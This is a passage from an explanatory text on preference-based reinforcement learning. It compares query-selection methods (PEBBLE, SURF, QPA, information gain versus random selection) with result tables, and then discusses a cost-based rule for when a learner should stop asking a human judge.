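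Hu and colleagues first tested PEBBLE on a navigation task in which an agent has to get from (1, 1) to (10, 10) on a plane as quickly as possible. The simulated judge prefers segments closer to the goal, and the learner may make eight queries about five-step segments. They chose queries by uniform sampling, by ensemble disagreement, or by a rule that picks from the most recently collected segments. The first two methods mostly selected segments from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned faster with the third, and its reward model discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward did, though it did not copy that reward accurately.

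To test the explanation in harder settings, the team changed only PEBBLE's query selection on three robot walking and running tasks. They measured how likely the current policy was to produce the behaviour in each queried segment. Under PEBBLE's usual rule, this likelihood was low. Restricting queries to recent segments considerably raised both the likelihood and the agents' returns. Results got worse when the team went back to drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from all stored segments.

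The complete method, QPA, draws queries at random from the latest 10 trajectories in most tasks. It also takes half of the agent's training experience from those trajectories and cuts each answered pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips that keep the same label. PEBBLE and SURF, the methods in the next table, both choose queries by disagreement. The figures are average returns, except for the door task, where they are success rates.

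| Task and number of queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running, 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing, 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door, 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

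QPA had the highest average of the three in all 15 combinations of task and budget the paper lists. Each figure averages five runs, which sometimes varied widely. On the walking quadruped, the standard deviation was about 300 for both PEBBLE and QPA. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the queries, because QPA changes the training too. The test that changed only the query selection is better evidence of that effect, though it covers just three tasks.

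Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. If the learned reward is off by at most ε on average over the states and actions the policy visits, the estimated value of that policy is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), plus any error from the training algorithm. Here γ is the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. The experiments use γ = 0.99, so a reward error of 0.01 can become a value error of 1.

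The bound concerns how well the learner evaluates the current policy. To improve the policy, the learner also needs information about behaviour the agent doesn't yet show. In the example from *PB²*, an agent trained with QPA stayed in the wrong part of the plane because none of the queries included better behaviour.

Asking about recent behaviour also tends to produce harder questions. Two segments from the last ten trajectories of the same policy are likely to look alike, which is the policy bias that DAPPER was designed to avoid. The judge in these experiments was a program that always named the segment with the higher return, so similarity did not cause wrong labels. In the walking test in *PB²*, when the teacher guessed on close pairs, QPA fell far behind policies trained to behave differently from one another. It did not fall far behind when the teacher was perfect.

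The comparisons most relevant to the current policy may not be the easiest to judge. A possible compromise is to compare a segment from the current policy with one from a deliberately different policy, so that at least one segment shows what the agent does now.

### Active selection on crowd-sourced answers

Most of this evidence comes from simulated judges. Zhou and Biyik also tested query selection on real people's answers, with less encouraging results.

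They first used simulated labels, roughly 5–15% of which were wrong. They compared selection by information gain with random selection for five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward. The table shows the difference in area under the learning curve, which measures how quickly the reward model learned to predict new comparisons. A positive difference means selection by information gain did better.

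| How the learner represents uncertainty | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF, their Kalman filter method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.12 | under 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted around the trained model) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Markov chain sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | under 0.001 |

Active selection clearly helped three of the five methods, the ensemble most. But when Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy as the selection rule, active selection no longer helped the two strongest methods, PreferenceEKF and Markov chain sampling.

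They then repeated the comparison on crowd-sourced answers that other researchers had collected, with 12 tasks and five runs of each. None of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the answers well.

Zhou and Biyik think the likely reason is that the answers came from many people with different preferences, which a method designed for one judge can't represent. If the labels contradict one another, no choice of pairs will make a single reward function fit them. So the result doesn't show that selecting pairs fails when one consistent person answers.

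A mismatch between the judge and the learner's assumptions may also have contributed. In the simulations, the labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, which the learner also used to calculate information gain. People don't follow that model exactly, so the calculation may favour pairs that they find harder than the model predicts. The reported results can't separate these explanations because they don't include how often people erred or whether they struggled more with the actively selected pairs.

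A designer who plans to pool answers from a crowd therefore has little reason to assume that information gain will save queries. Random selection takes little extra effort to run alongside it as a check.

### When to stop asking

A fixed budget encourages the learner to use every query, even if the last few hundred teach it almost nothing. Bıyık and colleagues propose giving each query a cost and choosing the one with the highest

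net value = information gain − cost

The learner stops asking when every available query has a negative net value. The designer can set the penalty subtracted from each query's value to reflect how long the person needs to answer, how many similar questions they have already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret.

If a query is worth asking only when it yields more than 0.2 bits, the hard pairs from the 1,000-query example are never worth asking about, because they yield only 0.14 bits per query on average. The easy pairs yield 0.36 bits at first, but less as the learner's predictions improve. They fall below 0.2 bits once the learner can predict about 95% of the winners.

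Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a set of queries can't yield more information than the sum of what each would yield if asked now. If every query has a negative net value now, then so does any combination of current and later queries.

The printed proof covers sets of queries fixed in advance. A learner that chooses each query after seeing the previous answer can sometimes do better, because one answer may show which query is worth making next. In such cases the rule could stop too early.

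The team tested the rule in four simulated environments, with a cost that favours questions about one feature at a time:

cost = ε − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

A pair that differs by 3 units in speed and 0.5 in clearance gets a penalty of ε − 2.5, while one that differs by 3 in both gets a penalty of ε. To set ε, the researchers simulated 100 users and found, for each run, the value that would make the rule stop once learning had levelled off. They then tested the average of these values on 100 new simulated users. In all four environments, the rule stopped close to the point where the total net value was highest.

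The test shows that one setting can work for many users, but it relied on the true reward weights to determine when learning had levelled off. A designer working with a real person doesn't know those weights and has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of the person's time.

The rule also depends on the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty. If all its reward hypotheses share the same mistake, the estimated information gain is close to zero and the learner stops asking with the wrong reward. If it overestimates the judge's reliability, it overestimates how much it will learn from each answer and keeps asking after the questions are no longer useful.
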